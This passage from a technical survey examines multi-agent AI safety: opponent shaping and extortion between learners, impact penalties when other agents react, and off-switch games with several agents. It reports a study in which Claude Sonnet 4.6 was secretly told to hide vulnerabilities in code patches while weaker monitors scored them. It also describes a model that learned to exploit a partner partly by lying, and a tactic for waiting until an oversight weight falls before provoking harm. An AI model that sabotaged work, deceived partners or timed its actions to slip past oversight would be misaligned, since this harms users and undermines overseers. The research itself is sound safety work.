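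If the other player always defects, both end up averaging 1. If it always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extorter then averages 3.73 and the other player 1.91, which is the most the other player can get. An agent that learns to raise its own payoff therefore learns to cooperate with its extorter. Press and Dyson did not prove that gradual learning always leads to cooperation, but it did in all the simulations they ran.

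The extorter in this example never learns, so the other player faces an ordinary MDP whose state is the last round, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning applies in full. The theorem guarantees that the agent will find its best response to a fixed partner, and the extorter profits from that response. A partner that counts as fixed under the freezing test can therefore steer an agent, if the partner's designer foresaw how the agent would learn.

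Press and Dyson allow one exception, in which a player who realises that the extorter might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of better terms. This works only if the extorter is still monitoring the play. People do not always keep refusing. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies, and more than half of the extorters ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given.

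Extortion may not last in an evolving population, though. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that the advantage of recognising and exploiting other strategies is short-lived, because those strategies evolve to counteract it.

### Shaping a whole learning run

LOLA looks only one update ahead and needs to differentiate the other agent's learning rule. Lu and colleagues removed both restrictions with M-FOS, which treats the opponent's entire learning run as one long game. Each move in this long game is a policy for the next episode of the ordinary game. After the agents play the episode and the opponent updates, M-FOS chooses its next policy. It is trained to maximize total reward over all the episodes (100 in the prisoner's dilemma), so it can give up reward early to gain more later.

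With LOLA's payoffs, M-FOS scored −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which scored −2.14. The naive learner adjusted its policy after every episode to raise its own reward, but did worse than if it had always defected, which guarantees an average of at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. This worked because the learner took many updates to respond fully to each change.

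M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had tried to exploit LOLA with a version that anticipates LOLA's update, but found no gain. M-FOS succeeded only when trained with a genetic algorithm. When Lu and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the two agents scored about −1.03 and −1.02. A failed attempt to exploit an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't be exploited.

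Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS agents mainly against naive learners, then gradually moved to pairing them with each other. Two agents trained this way reached −1.01 together, which is almost full cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS as a security case study and stresses that it needs no inside access to the opponent's learning rule. M-FOS did observe the opponent's current policy in the small matrix games, but only past play in the Coin Game.

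### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the value of the state, or how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour there. Many algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

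A₁(t) + βγ [Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] A₂(t)

Here A₂ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if agent 1 has recently done better than it expected and negative if it has done worse.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so agent 1 learns to take the action. If the sum is −2, the total is −1.5, so agent 1 learns not to take it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit-for-tat.

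Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form to the extra term in their method, under certain conditions on how the policies are parametrised. They also proved that their method's term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so agents already there do not drift away, whereas LOLA agents do in the x-y example. The method needs the other agent's advantages during training, which a developer would rarely have for another company's system.

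The formula extends to more than two agents. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. Their agents reached higher total wealth than agents trained with PPO. The researchers had first made mitigation spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise the game was not a social dilemma, meaning a conflict between individual and collective interests.

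### Shaping between language models

LOLA and M-FOS don't work on large language models without changes, but two experiments in 2025 adapted shaping to these models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, one as the shaper and the other as its opponent. The copies played repeated games by outputting one-word moves. The opponent updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper learned by an adaptation of M-FOS and updated only after five episodes. Its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, but the shaper never saw the opponent's parameters.

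| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average rewards per round over five training runs with a shaper, and five or ten without. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent again finished far below the 1 per round that constant defection would have guaranteed. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but each can hunt hare alone. Ordinary learners usually hunted hare, while a shaper led both players to hunt stag. An agent given the running count did not produce these effects unless it was also trained over several of the opponent's updates. The experiment covers one small model and a few two-move games, so it shows that shaping between language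 models is possible but not how often it would occur in deployment.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train a model that cooperates but is hard to exploit. In one of their games, two players exchange messages and then divide coins. In each round the coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, so both gain over time if the player who values the coins more takes them.

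Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy and earned 27.5 per round against copies of themselves. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 against copies of themselves and lost only slightly to greedy players, earning 26.2 to their 30.0. The method is not yet dependable, because two of eight training runs still produced greedy models and all three runs with a different model family broke down.

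More recent methods need less information about the other agent. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as a learning rule. After each match, it computes an update to the agent's policy from the agent's own record of play, with no access to the opponent's parameters, policy or rewards. It ranked first in a tournament against established shaping methods. It also ranked first in self-play, but for self-play the training objective credited each copy with the average of both copies' rewards, which favours cooperation from the start.

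In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a wide range of fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, until the agents could work out a partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. They then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. But when they trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and eventually both cooperated.

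### Fixed safety rules as targets

Many safety guarantees describe a rule that the agent follows whatever others do. For example, a delivery robot might always stop and back off when something blocks its way. A rival's robot that learns by trial and error will discover from reward alone, without knowing the rule, that blocking the first robot clears the pavement. The guarantee against collisions still holds, but the first robot's deliveries may stop. If backing off sometimes takes the first robot into the road, the rival's learning also makes this dangerous manoeuvre more common than it was in testing.

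Piche and colleagues saw a similar pattern. In the coin game, models trained to maximise the players' combined reward did very well with each other, earning 49.9 per round, but against greedy players they earned 17.5 while the greedy players earned 50.6. Even models trained with Advantage Alignment took somewhat more than their share when playing against the models that cooperated unconditionally to maximise combined reward. A model trained against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to exploit it, partly by lying about which player valued the coins more.

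But a fixed rule can still be safe from exploitation. The same training against a frozen Advantage Alignment model taught the newcomer to cooperate, because cooperating earned the highest reward. Tit-for-tat is safe in the same way, but only against patient partners. With Press and Dyson's payoffs, a partner who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 3 per round. A partner who alternates between defection and cooperation gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted average of 5/(1 + γ) per round, where γ is the partner's discount factor. Alternating is therefore better for a partner whose discount factor is below 2/3.

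A designer should therefore work out how partners of varying patience would best respond to the rule, and decide whether those responses are acceptable. Replacing the rule with a learning agent does not remove the problem, since naive learners did worse against shapers than they would have done by always defecting.

### Effects that the definitions leave out

A shaper also causes effects by changing other agents' internal states, and a safety definition may not count those effects. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) splits the gradient of an agent's objective into two terms. The direct term holds the other agent's internal state fixed, and the shaping term comes from changes in that state. LOLA is the case where the internal state is the other agent's parameters. The same split applies to any measure of harm.

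In the x-y example, suppose that y is the amount of harm to a bystander and the designer wants to keep it below 0.2. If the designer checks agent 1's options while holding agent 2 at y = 0, every choice of x passes, because x does no direct harm. But once agent 2 has learned, y equals x, so a LOLA agent with h = 0.5 causes harm of 0.5, and an agent that commits to its best x causes harm of 1.

The designer can include this effect in agent 1's objective by adding a penalty for the y that agent 2 will eventually learn. With a penalty of 0.8 per unit, the objective becomes x − x²/2 − 0.8x, which is highest at x = 0.2. Agent 1's payoff, excluding the penalty, falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The fix also requires a correct model of how agent 2 learns, which is hard to obtain for another company's system and harder for a person, whose preferences may shift.

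A simpler option is to reward the agent only for the current episode, so it gains nothing from what others learn between episodes. This removes the incentive M-FOS acts on, but the agent may still influence others without profiting from it. This option also fails against partners that adapt within an episode, as language models do. The extorters that Weis and colleagues trained maximised only the reward of a single game.

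Penalising all influence on others' learning would be too broad, because it would also penalise the shaper that led both players to the better outcome in the stag hunt, and any agent that teaches its partners to cooperate by answering defection with defection. The designer therefore has to specify which changes in the other learners count as harm.

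## Impact measures when others react

The penalty in an impact measure depends on a comparison with a baseline, usually what would otherwise have happened. This baseline is hard to define when other learners are present.

### How the penalty works

Krakovna and colleagues let the designer choose the baseline state s′ separately from the *deviation measure* d, which turns the difference between s′ and the actual state s into a number. At each step the agent receives

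r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward and β is a weight. A robot that gains 1 by walking through a vase will go round it if breaking the vase costs more than 1 in penalties. A robot whose task is to make an omelette will still break eggs, provided the reward for the omelette is large enough.

One simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Its flaw is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead adds up everything the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of g^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route and g is a discount factor of at most 1. With g = 1, R(x; y) is simply the probability of ever getting there. Then

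d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. If there are 100 states and breaking a vase cuts the agent off from 40 that it could have reached from the baseline, the penalty is 0.4 before weighting.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on the i-th of them after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

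Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s). Here λ is the weight, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Relative reachability counts only losses, but attainable utility also counts gains, because an agent that gains abilities may become harder to correct. As few as five random goals were enough in the gridworld tests. This is less surprising than it sounds, since a broken machine gets in the way of most plans for a factory.

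### Three baselines

| Baseline | Comparison state | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began | The agent resists changes that others make |
| Inaction | The present state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The present state if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent has no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion |

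Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first failure in a gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. On their scale, 1 is the best possible score and 0 means that the agent took the food away. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Eating is irreversible, so the agent can keep the starting state reachable only by stopping the meal. Both inaction baselines gave nearly optimal results, because the person would have eaten the food if the agent had done nothing. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so either penalty with the starting-state baseline did worse than no penalty.

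The person in Sushi follows a fixed rule, so the failure requires only that another agent be present. The simpler measure, difficulty of returning to the baseline, passed the test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum, and the agent had no reason to try to reduce it.

The inaction baseline fails in a different gridworld, where the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every later step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. So the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Other learners make this undoing more dangerous. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can do severe harm when people have since made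 decisions based on it. A robot that opened a shortcut through an office a year ago would have a reason to block it again, even if the staff had rearranged their desks around it.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo, because the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. To catch delayed effects, the designer simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a case in which this is not enough. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty.

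Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a car on a motorway, where an idle driver probably crashes. A designer could instead use a default policy that experts know to be safe, but such a policy is often hard to write. With other drivers on the road, its safety would also depend on how they respond to it.

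### Destroying what changes by itself

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tested the starting-state baseline in a larger world. Cells on a grid live or die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Cells called spawners keep producing new life at random. In one task, agents had to remove unwanted patterns and received a fixed penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

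| Penalty per changed cell | Task score | Damage to static patterns | Damage to self-changing patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Scores are fractions of the largest possible value. Random variation alone produces a score of about 0.1 in the last column, so agents without a penalty had almost no effect on the self-changing patterns. With a penalty of 0.5, agents did somewhat less damage to static patterns but destroyed most of the self-changing ones, because new growth counted as a departure from the starting state. These agents averaged 988 steps per level, compared with 131 without a penalty. With a penalty of 1.5, agents hardly did anything.

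SafeLife 1.0 contains no other agents, and its spawners do not learn. In a second task, where agents had to create patterns near spawners, moderate penalties caused no such destruction, so the effect depends on the task as well as the baseline.

### The gate

Sushi and SafeLife suggest that an agent's impact should be measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing. When other agents are present, that baseline depends on how they would have acted.

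Suppose a robot controls the gate to a storage area. Each day starts with the area empty and the gate open, and the robot gains 2 by closing the gate for the day. If the gate stays open, a visitor enters with probability p, and nobody can remove the visitor that day. The designer uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which is worth 1 if the area stays empty. The weight is 5, with no discounting or division by Scale.

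The attainable value of the goal is 1 if the robot closes the gate and 1 − p if it does nothing. The penalty for closing is therefore 5 × |1 − (1 − p)| = 5p, and closing is worthwhile as long as p is below 0.4. At p = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the robot closes the gate, while at p = 0.9 the penalty is 4.5 and it leaves the gate open. Only the visitor's behaviour differs between the two cases. Dividing by Scale, which here equals 1 − p, makes the penalty more sensitive to the visitor, with values of 0.56 at p = 0.1 and 45 at p = 0.9.

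Even a visitor who never learns can take the robot outside the scope of a proof. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that a penalty or bonus creates an *interference incentive* if some policy does better than the default policy when the task reward is set to zero. They reward the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but give it credit for a task only if a simulated reference agent that followed the default policy would also complete it. They prove that this removes interference incentives in deterministic environments, because an agent that follows the default policy always matches the reference agent, and no other policy can earn more credit.

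A visitor who enters at random, with probability p, can make reality differ from the simulation. Suppose the only future task needs an empty area. If the robot leaves the gate open, it gets credit only if the area stays empty both in reality and in the simulation, which has probability (1 − p)². If it closes the gate, the area stays empty in reality, and the probability of credit rises to 1 − p. At p = 0.1, this is 0.9 instead of 0.81, so the robot has an incentive to shut the visitor out even if it gains nothing else.

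Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than comparing two individual runs. They credit the idea to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Comparing probabilities would solve the problem for a visitor with a fixed p, because doing nothing would then match the baseline exactly. Attainable utility already has this property, because it compares expected values and its penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

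### What "doing nothing" means when others learn

Now suppose the visitor learns. At first it knows nothing about the storage area and would enter an open gate with probability 0.1. If the gate were open every day, the visitor would discover useful tools inside, and this probability would rise to 0.9. The robot closes the gate every day, so the visitor never learns about the tools.

To work out what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, a designer can either hold the visitor's current policy fixed or let the visitor relearn in a world where the gate stays open.

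| Visitor's policy in the comparison | p | Penalty for closing | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Relearned with the gate open | 0.9 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

With the visitor's policy held fixed, the robot keeps closing the gate and incurs a penalty of 0.5 a day. Without this habit, the visitor would come in nine days out of ten. The penalty never reflects this because the habit has kept the visitor from learning to want to come in.

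The stepwise baseline effectively holds the policy fixed. It starts from the present, including whatever others have learned so far, and adds at most the small effect of one more day's closure on their learning. Turner and colleagues intended it to allow for other agents' responses, and it does stop the agent from counteracting them. But it leaves out effects that build up through others' learning, including those of opponent shaping.

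Letting the visitor relearn captures these effects, but it requires a model of how the visitor learns from the robot's first day to the present. The baseline also may not be unique. If two visitors would have competed for the storage area, either might have ended up with it. The designer then has to choose one outcome or average over them, and the definition of the penalty doesn't specify which is right.

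Relearning can also make trivial actions look important. Lindner and colleagues warn that in an environment very sensitive to small changes, almost every action leads far from the baseline. The agent then does nothing unless the designer lowers the penalty weight, which leaves too little protection against real harm. Best-responding agents can produce this sensitivity, as in the left-right game.

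Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous when others can see the agent. Lindner and colleagues note that Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one in which the agent was never deployed, which can differ from one in which it is present but idle. For example, staff who see an idle robot beside the gate may stay away because they expect the gate to close.

### Did the impact really change?

A defender of impact measures can reply that the penalty works correctly in the gate example. If the visitor has learned to use the storage area, closing the gate now takes away more than it used to, so the penalty should rise from 0.5.

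This is right about the measure, because the definition still applies and gives a sensible result in each period if the designer has decided what the comparison means. But the designer still loses two things.

A weight tuned at one value of p can become unsuitable when p changes. Designers commonly start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its task. At p = 0.1, the robot closes the gate once the weight drops below 20. If the designer stops at 19, the robot stops closing the gate as soon as p passes 0.105. At p = 0.9, the weight must be below 2.2 before the robot closes the gate. If the designer settles on 2 and p later falls to 0.1, the penalty is only 0.2, which would hardly deter anything.

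The agent's estimates also lag behind changes in the environment. Turner and colleagues prove that their method converges if Q-learning does, with the auxiliary Q-values settling first, then the penalty, and finally the values of the agent's own actions. The proof assumes a fixed MDP. Suppose the robot estimates p by averaging all its observations, and p jumps to 0.9 after the robot has left the gate open 1,000 times at p = 0.1. The estimate needs another 600 days with the gate open to reach 0.4, where closing stops being worthwhile. Until then, the robot leaves the gate open only when it is exploring. If it does so one day in ten, the correction takes about 6,000 days. On about 5,400 of them, the robot closes the gate when it would have left it open under an accurate penalty.

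### Adjusting the weight as conditions change

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the problem of the tuned weight. They keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as small language models. Let U(s, a) be the agent's own score for an action, q_i(s, a) the score that overseer i gives it, and a₀ a safe default such as declining to act. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

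U(s, a) − λ_t Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

After each step, the controller observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the weight λ to λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α), where α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. The weight rises when the loss exceeds α and falls when it is below α.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss exceeds α by at most a constant divided by the number of steps. The total rise in the weight is η times the excess loss. Once the weight is high enough, the agent always chooses the default, which causes no loss by assumption. The weight therefore cannot keep rising, which also limits the excess loss. The proof allows any sequence of states, even one that an adversary picks, so it covers learning agents and worst-case ones.

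In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough of the three. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches. The target was 5 per cent, and 5.0 per cent of the chosen patches contained a vulnerability, compared with 55 per cent when the agent always chose the most thorough patch. But the chosen patches solved only 14.3 per cent of the issues, compared with 29.0 per cent without oversight and 12.0 per cent when the agent always took the default. In a separate test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 partway through. During that period, 6.1 per cent of the choices were vulnerable, compared with 18.2 per cent for a method based on majority voting.

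Overman and Bayati also compared their method with the original fixed weight in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In 70 steps of summer, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than theirs (88 against 61) and stood still for longer. In winter it did less harm (19 against 55), but it once waited 33 steps in the same place and visited only 19 cells, compared with 36. The seasons change on a schedule that the agent cannot affect, so these results are evidence about drift but not about other agents that respond to its policy.

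Other learners can make the guarantee's conditions hard to meet. Losses must be observed, but a visitor who finds the gate closed and walks away may leave no record. The default must also be safe in every state. The bound limits how often harm happens, but not when. With α = 0.05, 19 safe steps cancel the effect of one full loss on the weight. Another agent that anticipates this could behave well until the weight is low, then provoke a mistake when it would do the most harm. Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

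### Harm that no robot causes alone

Separate impact penalties for each agent can miss harm that the agents cause together. Suppose two large shelves are enough to block a warehouse corridor, and three robots each bring one in. If any one robot had done nothing, the other two would still have blocked the corridor, so each robot's stepwise penalty for the blockage is zero. As with the two office programs, this failure does not involve learning.

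Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that do no harm, or almost none, on their own. They model the team as a Markov decision process with two ranked objectives. The first is for each robot to do its own task as well as possible, within an allowed slack, and the second is for the team to reduce its side effects. A robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, but a joint penalty R_N depends on everyone's.

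The method starts by letting each robot plan for its task alone. A central monitor then works out the joint penalty for the combined plans and divides it among the robots, and they plan again with their own shares included. To find robot i's share in state s, the monitor considers the states s′ that differ only in things robot i controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. It calculates

b_i(s) = ½ [R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′)]

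B_i(s) = R_N(s) × b_i(s) / Σ_j b_j(s)

where R* is the largest possible joint penalty, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and B_i is the robot's blame.

Suppose the joint penalty is 10 whenever two or more large shelves are in the corridor, and 0 otherwise. With three large shelves, no robot can lower the penalty alone. Each has b = 5 (ignoring ε) and takes a third of the blame, so the formula covers a case that individual penalties miss. If one of the three robots is carrying a small shelf instead, either of the other two could bring the penalty to 0 alone. Those two have b = 10 and take 4 each. The robot with the small shelf still has b = 5 and takes 2, although it could have done nothing to help. This unfair share comes from the R* term, which the formula needs to assign blame when all three shelves are large.

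In a test with two real robots, Rustagi and Saisubramanian measured how often the robots were in states with side effects.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| Each robot plans for its task alone | 40.33% |
| Difference rewards, which use each robot's own effect on the penalty | 38.86% |
| Considerate rewards, which count the effect on others | 46.83% |
| Blame assignment, extended to unseen states by machine learning | 10.33% |

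The layout of the room made some side effects unavoidable. The standard deviations were about 5 to 7 percentage points, so only blame assignment stands out clearly. In simulations with 100 robots, the basic method took between 4 and 205 minutes, depending on the environment.

The robots' replanning creates a problem that resembles nonstationarity, because the monitor assigns blame for the original plans and the robots then change them. If two robots both leave a blocked corridor for the same alternative, they may block that one instead. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that side effects can persist for this reason, so they train a model to predict the penalty in new situations. The method also needs a central monitor that knows the joint penalty and can change the robots' rewards, which is unlikely if the robots belong to different companies.

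### Counting other agents' welfare

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can do. A penalty tied to one agent's own abilities may not cover agents that it creates. It may also miss harm to people whose abilities differ from the agent's. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives

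α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, each V is a possible value function for the others, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. A variant gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start, so it only discourages harm.

When the agents act at the same time, the agent receives a share of the others' rewards as they earn them. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with two agents that shared one key and each had to build a box in a factory. The results with α₁ = 1 were as follows.

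| α₂ | Considerate agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

The considerate agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, the considerate agent lets the other go first. But caring more about one agent can make another worse off. In another example, an agent that cared a great deal about a garden's owner built a fence around the garden, losing 50 itself and forcing a third agent to take a longer route.

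Alamdari and colleagues assume that the other agents follow fixed policies, which keeps the problem Markovian. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the approach with the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, and still treats the others as part of the environment, with fixed policies. Real students would learn that the robot always cleans up and might stop cleaning up themselves.

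The experiment with the key depends heavily on this assumption, because the designers programmed the second agent to return the key. An agent that learned from its own reward would probably keep it, since returning it takes a step. A considerate agent that had learned to wait would then never get into the factory and would score roughly −123 instead of −33.

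## Off-switch games with several agents

An impact penalty limits an agent's effects on the world, but it does not ensure that the agent will let a human stop it. The off-switch game models when an agent has a reason to accept being stopped. An agent that accepts being stopped when it is the only agent may no longer do so when others are present.

### Why an uncertain agent waits

In the one-agent game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or stop the action. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the human's payoff but does not know U.

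If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting (E[U]) or of switching off (0). Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 7 on average and waiting is worth 9, so the robot waits even though it is 90 per cent sure the action is good.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human allowed the action with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting would yield pE[U], which is never better than both alternatives. Real people fall between this extreme and perfect rationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)), where b measures irrationality. With b = 1, the human allows an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth 3 about 95 per cent of the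 time. As b grows, the probability approaches 1/2 for any U.

Now suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the robot waits exactly when

|m| ≤ s²/(2b)

Take m ≥ 0 first. Acting is then at least as good as switching off, so the robot only needs to compare waiting with acting. Waiting loses U whenever the human stops the action, which has probability 1/(1 + e^(U/b)), so

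value of waiting − value of acting = −E[U/(1 + e^(U/b))]

The stopping probability can also be written as

1/(1 + e^(u/b)) = e^(−u/2b) / (e^(u/2b) + e^(−u/2b))

Multiplying a normal density by e^(−u/2b) gives a positive constant times another normal density, with the same variance and a mean lower by s²/(2b). The difference therefore has the opposite sign to the average of u/(e^(u/2b) + e^(−u/2b)) under a normal distribution with mean m − s²/(2b). Replacing u with −u flips the sign of this function, so its average has the same sign as the mean of the distribution. Waiting is at least as good as acting exactly when that mean is zero or less, or equivalently when m ≤ s²/(2b). A mirror-image argument covers negative m, where the alternative to waiting is switching off.

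With s = b = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Doubling b or halving the variance halves it. Not waiting can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because in their simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

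The result also depends on the game lasting one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a robot that can propose other actions later. If the human tells it to switch off, the robot does better by doing nothing for a round and then proposing something else. Letting the human reply "not that, but stay on" removes this incentive. The essay makes similar points about human error and the downside of asking.

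### Adding a second agent

In the multi-agent game of Agrawal and colleagues, one human oversees several agents, which simultaneously choose to act, wait or switch themselves off. The agents and the human receive the same actual payoff, but the agents may hold different beliefs about what it will be, and they know each other's beliefs. If only agent 1 acts, the payoff is u₁, and if only agent 2 acts, it is u₂. If both act, it is f(u₁, u₂), where the *composition function* f describes how the two actions combine. The human knows these payoffs and chooses each option that the agents leave open with probability proportional to e^(payoff/b).

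An agent is *individually corrigible* if it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off when all the others have switched off. A group is corrigible if two conditions hold:

1. Everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium.
2. In every Nash equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off.

Only pure equilibria count, meaning those in which nobody randomises.

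Individual corrigibility carries over to the group if payoffs are additive, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. When both agents wait, the human chooses neither action, only the first, only the second, or both, with probabilities proportional to 1, e^(u₁/b), e^(u₂/b) and e^((u₁+u₂)/b). The sum of these terms factors into (1 + e^(u₁/b))(1 + e^(u₂/b)), so the human decides on each action independently, with the same probabilities as if it were the only one. Agent 2 contributes the same amount to the payoff whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 faces the same comparison as when it was alone. If both agents strictly prefer waiting when alone, both waiting is the only pure equilibrium. The proof extends to any number of agents and does not require normal beliefs.

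This guarantee is stronger than its statement in terms of equilibria suggests, because waiting is best whatever the other agent does, even if that agent learns, makes mistakes or tries to steer the first. But the proof only covers the other agents' choices among the three moves, not their effects on the human. If a dozen agents keep asking for approval and the tired human's b rises from 1 to 2, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and an agent with m = 0.3 and s = 1 stops waiting.

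### When the actions interact

Suppose agent 2 acts. If agent 1 waits, the human chooses between agent 2's action alone, worth u₂, and both actions together, worth f(u₁, u₂). Subtracting u₂ from both options leaves the human's probabilities unchanged, so the choice is between 0 and

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

The value z is agent 1's *marginal contribution*. Agent 1 therefore waits exactly when it would wait in the one-agent game for an action worth z. Agrawal and colleagues call this the marginal contribution principle.

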